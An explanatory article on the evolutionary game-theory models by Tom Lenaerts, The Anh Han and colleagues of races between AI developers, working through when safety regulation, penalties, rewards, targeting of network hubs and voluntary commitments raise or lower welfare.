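# Tom Lenaerts on when AI regulation helps and when it harms

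## Lenaerts, his co-authors and their model of an AI race

Tom Lenaerts is a Belgian computer scientist and full professor at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), where he co-heads the Machine Learning group. According to his ULB page, he has been academic director of FARI since January 2025. FARI is a Brussels institute for "AI for the common good" that ULB founded with the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. He is also affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and from 2022 to 2025 he was an expert for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that is now part of the OECD. His research ranges from bioinformatics to evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread among players who copy the more successful ones.

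Since 2019 Lenaerts and a small group of co-authors have used evolutionary game theory to ask when governments should restrain the companies or countries that compete to build AI. Their answer is that it depends on the race. Some races need rules, they argue, while in others the same rules would hold back useful work and leave the competitors worse off on average. The position is a joint one. The Anh Han of Teesside University is first author of most of the papers, and Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco C. Santos, both in Portugal, are the other regular contributors. The main papers are these:

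- January 2019: Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019), in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, set out a research agenda, which they took to a conference on AI, ethics and society in Honolulu.
- July 2019: Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built the baseline model on which everything later rests. The journal version followed in 2020.
- October 2020: Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added penalties and rewards. PLOS ONE published the journal version in January 2021.
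- December 2020: Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, gave some developers more connections than others. The journal version came out in Scientific Reports in February 2022.
- April 2021: the group turned to agreements between developers in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Technology in Society put the journal version online in December 2021 and printed it in February 2022.

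Lenaerts and Han were the two corresponding authors of the baseline paper, and Lenaerts presented it at a research meeting of the VUB AI Lab. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its open letters against autonomous weapons, helped fund the work. Han led the institute's grant, "Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race", from November 2018 to July 2021, according to Teesside University's entry for *Modelling and influencing the AI bidding war*.

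### Why they use a model

Han and colleagues say they use a model because data on AI races are scarce. They attribute this scarcity to a more general problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Cimpeanu and colleagues explain the Collingridge dilemma, the effects of a technology are hard to predict until people have developed and adopted it widely, and by then the technology is hard to control or change. Regulators therefore have little evidence if they act early and may be too late if they wait for more.

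As early as the 2019 agenda, Han and colleagues warned that exaggerating the risk could lead to overregulation and block useful AI, and that underestimating it would lead developers to omit precautions. They also thought the existing theory was too static. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had published a game-theoretic model of an AI race, but it did not cover how teams change their behaviour over time or how incentives might influence them.

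At best, a regulator can use a model of this kind to work out which missing facts would change the decision, but not to establish those facts. Lenaerts and his co-authors use theirs in roughly this way.

### One round of the race

In the model, two developers compete for supremacy in some field of AI, which could be medical imaging or something far more ambitious. The first to complete W steps, or rounds, wins a prize B. If both finish together, they split it. Lenaerts and his co-authors think the same model also fits patent races and drug development.

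In each round a developer chooses between two actions, SAFE and UNSAFE. SAFE means following safety precautions, which costs c and lets the developer advance at speed 1. UNSAFE means skipping them, which costs nothing and lets the developer advance at a faster speed s (s > 1). A developer who always plays SAFE needs W rounds to reach the end, and one who always plays UNSAFE needs W/s.

In each round, the developers also earn money from the products they already have on the market. They share this benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds. The model has one simple form of oversight. With probability p_fo, the detection probability, someone discovers that a developer is playing UNSAFE, customers shun its product, and it earns nothing in that round. A SAFE rival then takes all of b.

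The table gives a developer's payoff for one round, first as a formula and then as a number for the case with no detection. The numerical payoffs are calculated with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the values Han and colleagues use in most of their examples.

| Developer plays | Rival plays | Payoff for the round | With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, p_fo = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | b/2 − c | 1 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c | 0.6 |
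| UNSAFE | SAFE | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 | 2 |

Without detection, a developer earns more by choosing UNSAFE whatever the rival does. It earns 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival is not. The single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers would end up poorer by choosing UNSAFE than by being careful. Here they earn 2 each if both choose UNSAFE and only 1 each if both are careful. The model also leaves out any premium customers might pay for a safer product and any harm an unsafe one might do to people outside the race, so the case for safety has to rest on something else.

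Detection provides some of the incentive for caution. If p_fo, the probability that an UNSAFE developer is found out, rises to 0.5, a developer facing an UNSAFE rival earns 1.8 on average by being careful and 1.5 by being careless, so caution is now the better choice. Against a careful rival, UNSAFE still earns more, 1.2 compared with 1.

The setback risk, p_r, is the probability that a developer who always plays UNSAFE suffers an accident or failure and loses everything gained in the race. The risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer skips precautions, so a developer who plays UNSAFE half the time faces half of p_r, and one who never does faces no risk. In the main version of the model, the loss falls only on the developer who took the risk. In a supplement, the authors let part of the loss fall on the rival as well, but not on anyone outside the race.

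### From one round to a whole race

Han and colleagues limit developers to three of the many possible strategies. An always-safe developer plays SAFE in every round, an always-unsafe developer plays UNSAFE in every round, and a conditionally safe developer starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's previous move. The conditional strategy represents firms or countries that would rather be careful but cut corners when they see a competitor pulling ahead. This kind of tit-for-tat is good at sustaining cooperation in other repeated games, and they wanted to know whether it would do the same in an AI race.

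They then work out what each strategy earns per round, averaged over a whole race. For the two unconditional strategies the results are:

- always-safe against always-safe: B/(2W), plus the SAFE–SAFE payoff from the table
- always-safe against always-unsafe: the SAFE–UNSAFE payoff alone, since the slower developer never gets the prize
- always-unsafe against always-safe: (1 − p_r) × (sB/W, plus the UNSAFE–SAFE payoff)
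- always-unsafe against always-unsafe: (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W), plus the UNSAFE–UNSAFE payoff)

The model multiplies B by s for an UNSAFE winner because it measures the prize per round, and an UNSAFE winner gets the same prize in W/s rounds instead of W. With s = 1.5, the model therefore counts two reckless developers who split B as gaining 50 per cent more from the prize, before any setback, than two careful developers who split the same B, even though their shares per race would be identical. Averaging per round makes sense if developers go straight on to another race when one ends, or if society gains in proportion to how soon the technology arrives. If neither holds, the model overstates the value of speed.

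The number of rounds can also be random. In the incentives paper, Han and colleagues let chance decide after each round whether another is needed, and W becomes the average number of rounds.

### Imitation and risk dominance

Nobody in the model calculates an optimal plan. A population of developers, 100 in the baseline paper, meet one another in two-sided races, and now and then one developer compares results with another and may switch to the other's strategy. If the first earns f_A and the second f_B, the probability of switching is

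1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The parameter β sets how strongly differences in earnings affect whether one developer copies another. At β = 0, earnings have no effect and the probability of copying is 50 per cent. At β = 0.1, the value used for most of the baseline results, a developer copies a rival who earns 10 more with a probability of about 73 per cent, and one who earns 1 more with a probability of about 52 per cent. Developers therefore often make mistakes, such as copying a strategy that earns less.

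Very occasionally, a developer also tries a strategy at random. The authors assume this is so rare that the population settles on a single strategy before it happens again. They therefore only need to calculate, for each pair of strategies, how likely one newcomer's strategy is to take over a population in which everyone else plays the other. If payoffs had no effect, this probability would be 1 in 100. From these probabilities, they compute the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run, and they use this share to report which strategy "dominates".

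For large populations there is a shortcut. Strategy A is risk-dominant over strategy B when A is more likely to take over a population of B than the reverse, and this is the case when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B),

where π(A,B) is what A earns against B. Put differently, A is risk-dominant if it earns more than B against an opponent who is equally likely to be playing either. The word "risk" in the name is an old term from game theory and has nothing to do with accidents or p_r.

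### Early and late races

The outcome under these rules depends most on how the prize compares with the income developers earn during the race. Han and colleagues call a race early when the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b, the gain from a single round, and late when it is much smaller. Their standard prize is B = 10,000. With W = 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round against a b of 4, so the race is early. With W = 1,000,000, it is worth 0.01 per round, so the race is late. Two careful developers each earn 100 from their products and 5,000 from the prize in the short race. In the long race, they each earn 1,000,000 from products and still only 5,000 from the prize.

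The next table applies the formulas to both races, with a setback risk of 0.6 and no detection.

| Average payoff per round | Early race (W = 100) | Late race (W = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-safe against always-safe | 51 | 1.005 |
| Always-safe against always-unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always-unsafe against always-safe | 60.96 | 0.966 |
| Always-unsafe against always-unsafe | 30.8 | 0.803 |

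In the early race, two careful developers earn 51 each and two careless ones only 30.8, so the developers as a group do better with safety. Yet always-unsafe is risk-dominant, because its payoffs against the two strategies add up to 91.76 (60.96 against always-safe and 30.8 against itself), while those of always-safe add up to only 51.6 (51 against itself and 0.6 against always-unsafe). Recklessness spreads because a careful developer earns almost nothing against a reckless one, even though a developer who always plays UNSAFE loses everything more often than not. Conditional safety helps little, since by the time the conditional developer reacts, the rival is already a step ahead and goes on to take the prize. Matching the rival's speed from the second round on raises the conditional developer's payoff from 0.6 to about 2, still far below 51.

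In the late race the prize barely affects the payoffs. Always-unsafe is still slightly ahead, at 1.769 against 1.605. A detection probability of just 0.1 reverses the order, to 1.665 against 1.845, while the same amount of monitoring has almost no effect in the early race. The conditional strategy also does well in the late race, because losing the prize no longer matters and there are hundreds of thousands of rounds in which to match the rival. The simulations in the baseline paper show the same pattern at this level of risk, with always-unsafe taking over in early races and the safe and conditional strategies in late ones.

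The late-race result probably favours conditional safety somewhat too much. A conditional developer who meets an always-unsafe rival plays UNSAFE in every round but the first, so under the model's own rule it should run nearly the full setback risk, but the payoff matrix applies that risk only to the always-unsafe strategy. Lenaerts and his co-authors may have meant accidents to strike only the winner, which is how they word the rule in later papers. With the numbers used here and no detection, conditional safety is risk-dominant over always-unsafe in a very long race once p_r exceeds 0.25. If the conditional developer ran the risk too, p_r would have to exceed 0.5.

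In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, members of the group renamed the two kinds of race "AI sprints" and "AI marathons" and advised regulators to establish how long each race is likely to last. The labels are handy but a little misleading, because the definition depends on the prize as well as the length. If the prize rises from ten thousand to ten billion, a race of a million rounds is worth 10,000 per round, which makes it as much a sprint, in the model's terms, as any race of a hundred rounds.

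## When regulation raises welfare and when it lowers it

In this model, regulation can be justified only if developers who copy one another end up doing something other than what is best for them as a group. Han and colleagues determine what is best by comparing a population in which everyone plays SAFE with one in which everyone plays UNSAFE. They determine what developers end up doing by finding which strategy is risk-dominant. Both answers depend heavily on the setback risk, but they change at different levels of it.

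### The two boundaries of an early race

In an early race the prize is so large that income from products hardly matters, and leaving that income out keeps the algebra short. Without it, two always-safe developers earn B/(2W) each per round, and two always-unsafe ones (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W). Safety is therefore better for the group when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), or p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For risk dominance, what counts is the sum of a strategy's payoffs against both kinds of opponent. An always-safe developer gets half the prize against another careful developer and nothing against a careless one. An always-unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one. That makes three halves instead of one, again with the factor s for speed and the factor 1 − p_r for the setback risk. Always-safe is risk-dominant when

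B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The same boundary applies to conditional safety, which also loses the prize to a careless rival.

With s = 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Including income from products, in a race of 100 rounds without detection, moves the first to 0.34 and leaves the second at 0.78. The speed advantage matters much more. The boundaries are 0.09 and 0.70 if skipping precautions makes development only 10 per cent faster, and 0.80 and 0.93 if it makes development five times as fast. In the model, that fivefold speed is worth even a 79 per cent chance of losing everything.

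### What regulation does in each zone

The boundaries divide early races into three zones, which the table shows for s = 1.5. Payoffs are per round, calculated for a race of 100 rounds without detection. Two careful developers earn 51 each whatever the risk.

| Zone | Setback risk | Two careless developers earn | Developers come to play | Effect of making everyone play SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
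| Innovation | below 0.33 | 69.3 each at p_r = 0.1 | UNSAFE | average payoff falls from 69.3 to 51 |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | 30.8 each at p_r = 0.6 | UNSAFE | average payoff rises from 30.8 to 51 |
| Compliance | above 0.78 | 7.7 each at p_r = 0.9 | SAFE | none |

Regulation that enforces safety raises social welfare only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone it has nothing to change, because careless developers already do so badly that few others copy them. In the innovation zone it lowers welfare, which Lenaerts and his co-authors call over-regulation. The loss is greatest when the risk is low and the speed advantage is large, which is also where payoffs in the model are highest. Han and colleagues see some use for encouragement outside the dilemma zone, because developers who are still experimenting or are slow to copy success may need a push towards the behaviour that suits them,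 whether that is caution or risk-taking.

The form of oversight in the model does not work in the dilemma zone, so a regulator who knows that a race is there still has to find a measure that does. A careless developer that is caught loses its sales for that round but can still win the prize. By the payoff formulas, even if carelessness were detected in every round, the second boundary would fall only from 0.78 to 0.76. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which a developer caught once keeps losing sales in later rounds, and the early-race results stayed the same. They conclude that controlling the speed of development is essential in early races.

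### More competitors

Adding competitors makes the dilemma zone larger. With N developers in a race, the first boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, because careful and careless groups divide the same prize among the same number of members. The second boundary becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s),

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For two developers N × H_N equals 3, as before. For five it is about 11.4, and with s = 1.5 the boundary rises to 0.94. For ten developers it is 0.98. One careless developer is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

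Han and colleagues write that the compliance zone disappears as competitors join. By their formula, it becomes very small but vanishes only in the limit, which makes little practical difference. In a crowded early race, developers will hardly ever become careful by themselves, while the range in which enforced safety does harm is no wider than it is with two developers.

### Late races and too much caution

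In a late race the prize drops out of the calculation and only the payoffs for single rounds remain. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and a detection probability of 0.5, these are again 1 and 1.8 for a careful developer facing a careful and a careless rival, and 1.2 and 1.5 for a careless developer, before any setback. Two careless developers therefore do better than two careful ones when 1.5 × (1 − p_r) is greater than 1, which means at any risk below 0.33. But always-safe is risk-dominant over always-unsafe when

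1 + 1.8 > (1 − p_r) × (1.2 + 1.5),

and since 2.8 is greater than 2.7, this holds at every level of risk, even zero. Below 0.33, caution tends to spread although the developers would earn more if all of them were careless.

At a risk of 0.2, developers face a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns more by being careful, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both were careless. Against a careful rival, a developer earns 1 by being careful and 0.96 by being careless. Against a careless rival, it earns 1.8 by being careful and 1.2 by being careless. A careful developer gains when its careless rival is exposed, because it then has the whole market to itself. If both are careful, neither can gain this way, and both still pay for their precautions.

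In the 2022 network paper, Cimpeanu and colleagues state the opposite. They print both late-race conditions with "less than" where the payoffs require "greater than", which makes safety appear best at low risk. This is almost certainly a slip, since the baseline paper has the correct signs and Cimpeanu and colleagues later recommend more risk-taking in this zone because the risk is low. Their formula for risk dominance is also the one for a race without detection, where the boundary is 0.64.

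For this kind of dilemma, Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring. At a risk of 0.2, removing detection makes always-unsafe risk-dominant, and two developers who follow that strategy then earn 1.6 each instead of 1.2. The extra 0.4 all comes from customers who would have refused the product had they known how it was made. The model does not include customers' welfare, so it cannot be used to judge whether they are better off not knowing. At high risk the recommendation changes, and average payoffs in the simulations are highest with an intermediate amount of monitoring.

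The argument that there can be too much caution is weaker for a late race without detection. Safety is then best for the group only when the risk is above 0.5, and conditional safety is risk-dominant below that level only because the payoff matrix does not apply the setback risk to it. The example with a detection probability of 0.5 does not have this problem, because it compares only the two unconditional strategies.

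Extra competitors also widen the late-race dilemma, partly because the model keeps the total benefit b fixed however many developers share it, while each careful developer pays the full cost c. With b = 4 and c = 1, four careful developers spend everything they earn on precautions. For their five-developer examples, Han and colleagues raise b to 6, which leaves each careful developer 0.2 per round, compared with 1.2 for a careless one before detection or setbacks. Safety is then best for the group only if the risk is above 0.83. The effect would be smaller in a market that grew as firms entered it.

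### "Sprints" and "marathons"

Members of the group gave the public simpler advice. In The Conversation, they wrote that it would make sense to regulate AI sprints, that AI marathons need regulation less urgently, and that the races due to end soonest would be the most important to regulate. Teesside University's *Media contributions* page dates the article to 15 March 2021, well after the baseline paper. That paper makes a narrower claim, that an early race needs regulation only if it falls in the dilemma zone. A sprint with a setback risk of 0.2 and a speed advantage of 1.5 falls outside that zone. Two careless developers in such a race earn 61.6 per round, and a rule enforcing safety would reduce this to 51.

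The simpler version is defensible as a rule for setting priorities. In the model, it is in early races that developers take too many risks, while the usual problem in late races is that they take too few. But a short race is, on its own, a weak reason to regulate. Suppose that every level of setback risk between 0 and 1 is equally likely, an assumption not made in the paper, and that a regulator enforces safety in every 100-round race at no cost. The gains in the dilemma zone then add 7.4 per round to the average payoff and the losses in the innovation zone subtract 4.4, so the net benefit is only 3. The advice to regulate sprints depends much more on the setback risk than the article suggests.

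### Is finishing sooner a gain in itself?

The innovation zone depends on averaging payoffs per round. Lenaerts and his co-authors do not report the result of counting welfare per race instead, but readers can calculate it from the payoffs.

Over a whole race of 100 rounds without detection, two careful developers earn 5,100 each. Two careless developers finish after about 67 rounds. Each earns 5,000 from the prize and 133 from products, and keeps this with probability 1 − p_r. Carelessness is better for the group only if 5,133 × (1 − p_r) exceeds 5,100, which requires a setback risk below 0.65 per cent, so the early innovation zone almost vanishes. If developers still judge one another by earnings per round, the second boundary stays at 0.78 and nearly everything below it becomes a dilemma zone. If they also compare totals per race, the boundary falls to about 0.66.

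Neither way of counting is obviously right. Speed has some value even in a single race because people get the benefits earlier, and that value depends on how much earlier. Suppose that a careful race takes three years and a careless one two, and that society values a benefit 5 per cent less for each year of delay. The first boundary is then about 0.05 rather than 0.33. To justify 0.33, the extra year would have to be worth half the prize, as it might be if the winners could start another equally valuable race at once. The objection is weaker in late races, because nearly all the income comes from selling products, which developers would presumably keep selling after the race ends.

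Later work with the same game has moved towards counting totals over the whole race. *Humans Are More Diverse*, an experimental study from 2026, describes a version in which a company keeps or loses everything it has accumulated. An UNSAFE move still advances the company by 1.5 instead of 1, but the race now ends at random, with a 0.2 probability of stopping after the fifth round and after each later one. Moving faster can therefore put a company ahead of its rival, but it doesn't bring the prize any sooner.

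### Harm to people outside the race

In The Conversation, members of the group listed harms such as discrimination against disadvantaged communities and the development of autonomous weapons. These harms fall largely on people outside the competition, whom the model does not count. The first boundary is easy to recalculate with these people included, although the baseline paper does not do so.

Suppose that a setback which wipes out the prize also costs outsiders an amount D. Two careful developers together produce B/W per round. Two careless ones produce sB/W with probability 1 − p_r and cause a loss of sD/W with probability p_r. Safety is better for everyone taken together when

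p_r > (1 − 1/s) × B/(B + D).

With s = 1.5, the first boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if the harm to outsiders equals the prize, and to 0.03 if it is nine times the prize. The second boundary stays at 0.78 because developers who do not bear the harm have no reason to change their behaviour. The dilemma zone between the two boundaries therefore widens by the amount the first one falls.

Outsiders can also benefit from AI, and Lenaerts and his co-authors worry about over-regulation partly because it could sacrifice benefits such as better cancer diagnosis. If a successful race is worth an extra E to the public, B + E replaces B in the formula. If E is four times the prize and D equals the prize, the boundary is 0.28, not far below the original. The boundary depends on the size of the harm relative to all the benefits, private and public. The original boundary may be nearly right for a modest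 product whose failures hurt few people, but it is much too high for a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

Han reached a similar view in later work without Lenaerts. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) extended the model to a market where private regulators check AI companies against government targets. They wrote that assuming only the unsafe company bears the risk "appears to be inaccurate", because a disaster could hurt the whole industry and companies are unlikely to pay for harm to citizens. When they added large enough harms to outsiders, over-regulation was no longer an important concern.

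Purely as an illustration, Bova and colleagues suppose that large language models carry a disaster risk of around 50 per cent and that skipping precautions makes development about four times as fast. Without harm to outsiders, this risk is below the first boundary of 0.75, so the technology belongs in the innovation zone, and they expect regulation to bring mainly over-regulation. By the formula above, harm to outsiders worth more than half the prize would put the same technology in the dilemma zone.

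The closest the baseline paper comes to a reply is a supplementary analysis of setbacks that the racers share. When a careless developer suffers a setback, its careful rival also loses a fraction γ of its own earnings, from nothing at γ = 0 to everything at γ = 1. In early races neither boundary moves, because the careful rival earns very little and so has almost nothing to lose. In late races, sharing the setback makes caution less attractive, and the boundary for conditional safety rises until, at γ = 1, it meets the boundary for what is best for the group. Han and colleagues infer that shared risk reduces the need to intervene in late races.

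This answers a narrower objection. The analysis redistributes losses among the competitors, and no developer can lose more than it has earned in the race, so D is still zero. It also leaves the payoff of two careless developers unchanged, which assumes that neither one's accident could ruin the other. If their accidents were independent and either one ruined both, the chance of keeping the prize would be (1 − p_r)² and the early dilemma zone would run from 0.18 to 0.71 instead of 0.33 to 0.78. Bova and colleagues likewise find a larger dilemma zone when the risk is collective.

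Lenaerts has since co-written a partial defence of the original assumption. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first and most directly on its developers and immediate users. They also call existing models of AI races incomplete because the models neglect social context, including whether users trust the products. Even if they are right about who is hurt first, users are outside the race and the model leaves out their losses.

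## Penalties, rewards, commitments and influential developers

To tell which zone a race is in, a regulator has to know both the setback risk and the speed advantage. Suppose the setback risk in an early race is 0.75. The race is in the compliance zone if skipping precautions makes development 10 per cent faster, in the dilemma zone if it makes it 50 per cent faster, and in the innovation zone if it makes it five times as fast. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* treats not knowing these two numbers, a case of the Collingridge dilemma, as the main obstacle to penalising only the risk-takers who ought to be stopped. Lenaerts and his co-authors have looked for measures that help in the dilemma zone and do little harm if the race is in another zone.

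### Penalties

Han and colleagues began with developers who police one another. In their 2020 paper on incentives, they add a punishing developer, who always plays SAFE. If its rival has just played UNSAFE, it slows the rival by s_β and itself by s_α. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it. The punishment reduces speed because lost sales hardly matter in an early race.

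In the simplest case both developers lose the same speed, s_α. After the first round the careless developer advances at s − s_α, and it finishes the race after

r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

rounds. When the prize is large, punishers are risk-dominant over always-unsafe developers if

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

Without a penalty, r is W/s and the threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), as before. As s_α approaches s, the length of the race grows without limit and the threshold falls towards 1 − 1/s, the lower edge of the dilemma zone. The table shows intermediate values for s = 1.5 and W = 100.

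| Speed lost by each developer | Rounds until the careless developer wins | Risk above which punishers prevail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 132 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | never | 0.33 |

Han and colleagues remark that the condition is easier to meet when r is small. Their derivation implies the opposite, but the advice they draw, to slow the rival as much as possible, is correct. Following that advice also greatly slows the punisher. A punisher that gives up a speed of 1 makes no further progress, and one that gives up more loses ground it has already covered.

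Even so, a penalty that also slows the punisher works better here than in most games of cooperation, where punishment helps only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher. This is partly because developers in the model compare their earnings per round. When both are slowed by the same amount, the careless developer stays ahead and still wins the prize, unless the penalty stops it completely. The penalty only spreads the prize over more rounds. If developers compared their earnings per race instead, this delay would deter almost nobody.

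Penalties that slow the rival a lot and the punisher only a little do not have this weakness, but they cause over-regulation. Suppose that punishing reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the rival's by 1. The punisher then advances at 0.7 and the careless developer at 0.5, so the punisher overtakes it and wins after about 142 rounds. By the payoff formulas, the punisher earns 71.5 per round against a careless rival and 51 against another punisher. A careless developer earns 1.7 against a punisher and at most 77 against another careless developer. The punisher's payoffs sum to 122.5 and the careless developer's to at most 78.7, so punishers are risk-dominant even if carelessness carries no risk.

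When the risk of a setback is low, developers would earn more if they were all careless. Punishers react to a rival's conduct regardless of the risk, so they cannot take this into account. In the simulations, punishment does only partial damage, because punishers earn exactly as much among themselves as careful developers who never punish. The population can therefore drift from punishers to non-punishers, and once nobody punishes, careless developers can return. The same cycle limits the benefit of penalties in the dilemma zone.

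### Rewards

A rewarding developer also plays SAFE in every round, but it helps careful rivals instead of hindering careless ones. It raises the speed of a SAFE rival by s_β, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, and again gives up s_α of its own. Rewarders are risk-dominant over always-unsafe developers when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

With s = 1.5, s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1, the threshold is 0.62 instead of 0.78. Rewards lower it only if the recipient gains more than the giver loses, whereas a penalty can lower it even when both sides lose equally.

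Rewarders rarely become common, because an always-safe developer can accept help and give none. With these numbers, an always-safe developer that meets a rewarder advances at 2 while the rewarder slows to 0.7. The always-safe developer takes the whole prize and earns 201 per round, while the rewarder earns 1. Always-safe developers therefore replace rewarders, and always-unsafe developers then replace the always-safe ones. Above the threshold, rewarders can in turn replace the always-unsafe developers. Han and colleagues describe rewarders as a catalyst because, though few, they bring a careless population back to safety.

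In most of the dilemma zone, penalties reduce UNSAFE development at least as much as rewards. The exception is rewards that take a good deal from the giver but add much more to the recipient, such as one that takes 1.5 and adds 3. If both punishers and rewarders are present, the punishers drive out the rewarders because, as careful developers, they receive rewards without giving any. Competitors policing one another would therefore tend towards penalties, whichever the regulator preferred.

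In the innovation zone, though, rewards do not reduce UNSAFE development. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using rewards when the risk is unknown and considering strong penalties when it is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products. They note that their advice on rewards agrees with data on rewards in British innovation policy.

The rule is sensible if over-regulation is the mistake to fear most, but not knowing the level of risk doesn't by itself show that it is. If every level of risk is equally likely, enforcing safety without cost in all 100-round races gains more in the dilemma zone than it loses in the innovation zone. Rewards would avoid that loss, but at the values above they make rewarders risk-dominant only in roughly the top third of the dilemma zone. A regulator who worried about harm to the public would have even more reason to accept some over-regulation.

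Rewards also change what is best for the group. Two rewarders who help each other advance at 1.7, faster than two careless developers, and earn 86 each per round, while two careless developers earn at most 77 each, even at zero risk. Where help is this effective, UNSAFE development is no longer the best outcome in the innovation zone, but developers who take help without giving it prevent mutual help from lasting. A government might solve this by paying for the help itself, but Han and colleagues leave incentives from institutions to later work. They also list simplifications that matter for any such scheme: developers with the same strategy move at the same speed, whether rich or poor, and nobody can choose a level of caution between SAFE and UNSAFE.

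### Influential developers

In the models of penalties and rewards, any developer can compete with any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed developers on networks, where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. The zones hardly changed on a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, but they changed a great deal on scale-free networks, where most developers have few links and a few hubs have very many.

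On these networks, safety spread at lower levels of risk in early races, so the part of the dilemma zone that needed regulation shrank but did not disappear. In late races, developers took more of the risks that are worth taking under the model, and occasionally some that are not. Both effects were stronger on networks with more clustering, where a developer's rivals also tend to compete with one another.

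This is probably partly because neighbours imitate a successful hub. In an early race with a setback risk of 0.5, a careless hub earns about 38 per round on each link once its neighbours have become careless too, while a careful hub among careful neighbours earns 51. Each developer's score is the sum over all its links, so a hub with fifty links scores about 650 more per round when it and its neighbours are careful, and the neighbours copy its caution.

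This suggests regulating a few influential developers instead of all of them. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by making some developers permanently SAFE, starting with the best connected, the hubs. In an early race with a risk of 0.5, converting the hubs sharply increased safety in the rest of the population, and then converting less connected developers added much less. At a risk of 0.1, where the model favours UNSAFE development, the same intervention reduced UNSAFE development only gradually. A regulator unsure of the risk could therefore restrain the hubs of an early race and lose relatively little if the race proved to be in the innovation zone.

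In a late race, by contrast, a single permanently safe developer in the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone else safe. That is welcome at a risk of 0.3, but it also happened at 0.1, where the developers would have earned more by taking risks. Cimpeanu and colleagues think conditional strategies might soften the effect, though they did not include any. A regulator who targets hubs may therefore not need to know the setback risk, but still has to know how long the race will last.

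The benefit of uneven networks also depends on adding up each developer's payoffs across its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's score by its number of links, as if every link took resources to maintain, the results were close to those for a population without hubs. This makes it hard to assess their suggestion that policymakers might promote unevenness, and they leave how to do this to further research. The argument fits a broad industry, with a few large firms active in many markets, better than it fits a handful of leading AI companies that all compete with one another. Those companies resemble the fully connected population, in which network structure brings no benefit.

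### Binding commitments

In the 2021 paper the group stopped trying to find the right penalty for carelessness and penalised only broken promises. Before a race, each developer decides whether to commit to playing SAFE in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both commit, and signing may carry a small cost. The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Commits? | If both have committed | If there is no agreement |
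|---|---|---|---|
| Committed punisher (PS) | yes | plays SAFE and slows a rival who cheats | plays UNSAFE |
| Committed non-punisher (AS-in) | yes | plays SAFE, never punishes | plays UNSAFE |
| Cheat (AU-in) | yes | plays UNSAFE | plays UNSAFE |
| Careful non-signer (AS-out) | no | does not apply | plays SAFE |
| Open refuser (AU-out) | no | does not apply | plays UNSAFE |

The scheme does not punish developers who openly refuse to sign, because they have promised nothing. This is intended when risk is low, since playing UNSAFE is then best for the group in the model. But refusers gain no advantage over committed developers, who also play UNSAFE when a rival refuses to sign.

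A developer who stayed careful in that situation would lose the prize. A committed punisher instead matches the refuser, so the two earn the same when they meet and differ only in what each earns against its own kind. In a race of 100 rounds with s = 1.5, two committed developers earn 51 each, before subtracting the cost of signing, and two refusers earn 77 × (1 − p_r) each. Commitment is therefore risk-dominant over open refusal when the risk p_r is above 0.34, which is also where safety becomes better for the group. Developers don't have to calculate the risk, because they learn which choice earns more by copying one another. At a risk of 0.1, they copy the refusers.

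In the simulations in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, open refusers dominate at low risk, committed punishers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and various kinds of careful developers at higher risks. With the penalty described above, which slows the punisher a little and the punished developer a lot, safety spreads through much of the innovation zone if developers cannot make agreements. This over-regulation disappears once they can. With a penalty that reduces both sides' speed by 1, agreements mainly help in the dilemma zone, where they reduce the UNSAFE development that remains under punishment alone.

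Commitments are vulnerable to cheats, who sign to find careful rivals. Only the penalty stops them from profiting. When the punisher loses 0.3 and the cheat loses 1, the cheat loses the race. When both lose 1, the cheat still wins, and by the earlier formula punishers are risk-dominant over cheats only above a risk of 0.60. So some cheats survive in the simulations when punishment is inefficient. Lenaerts and his co-authors conclude that signatories need an effective way to punish violations, and suggest damaging the violator's public reputation as one possibility.

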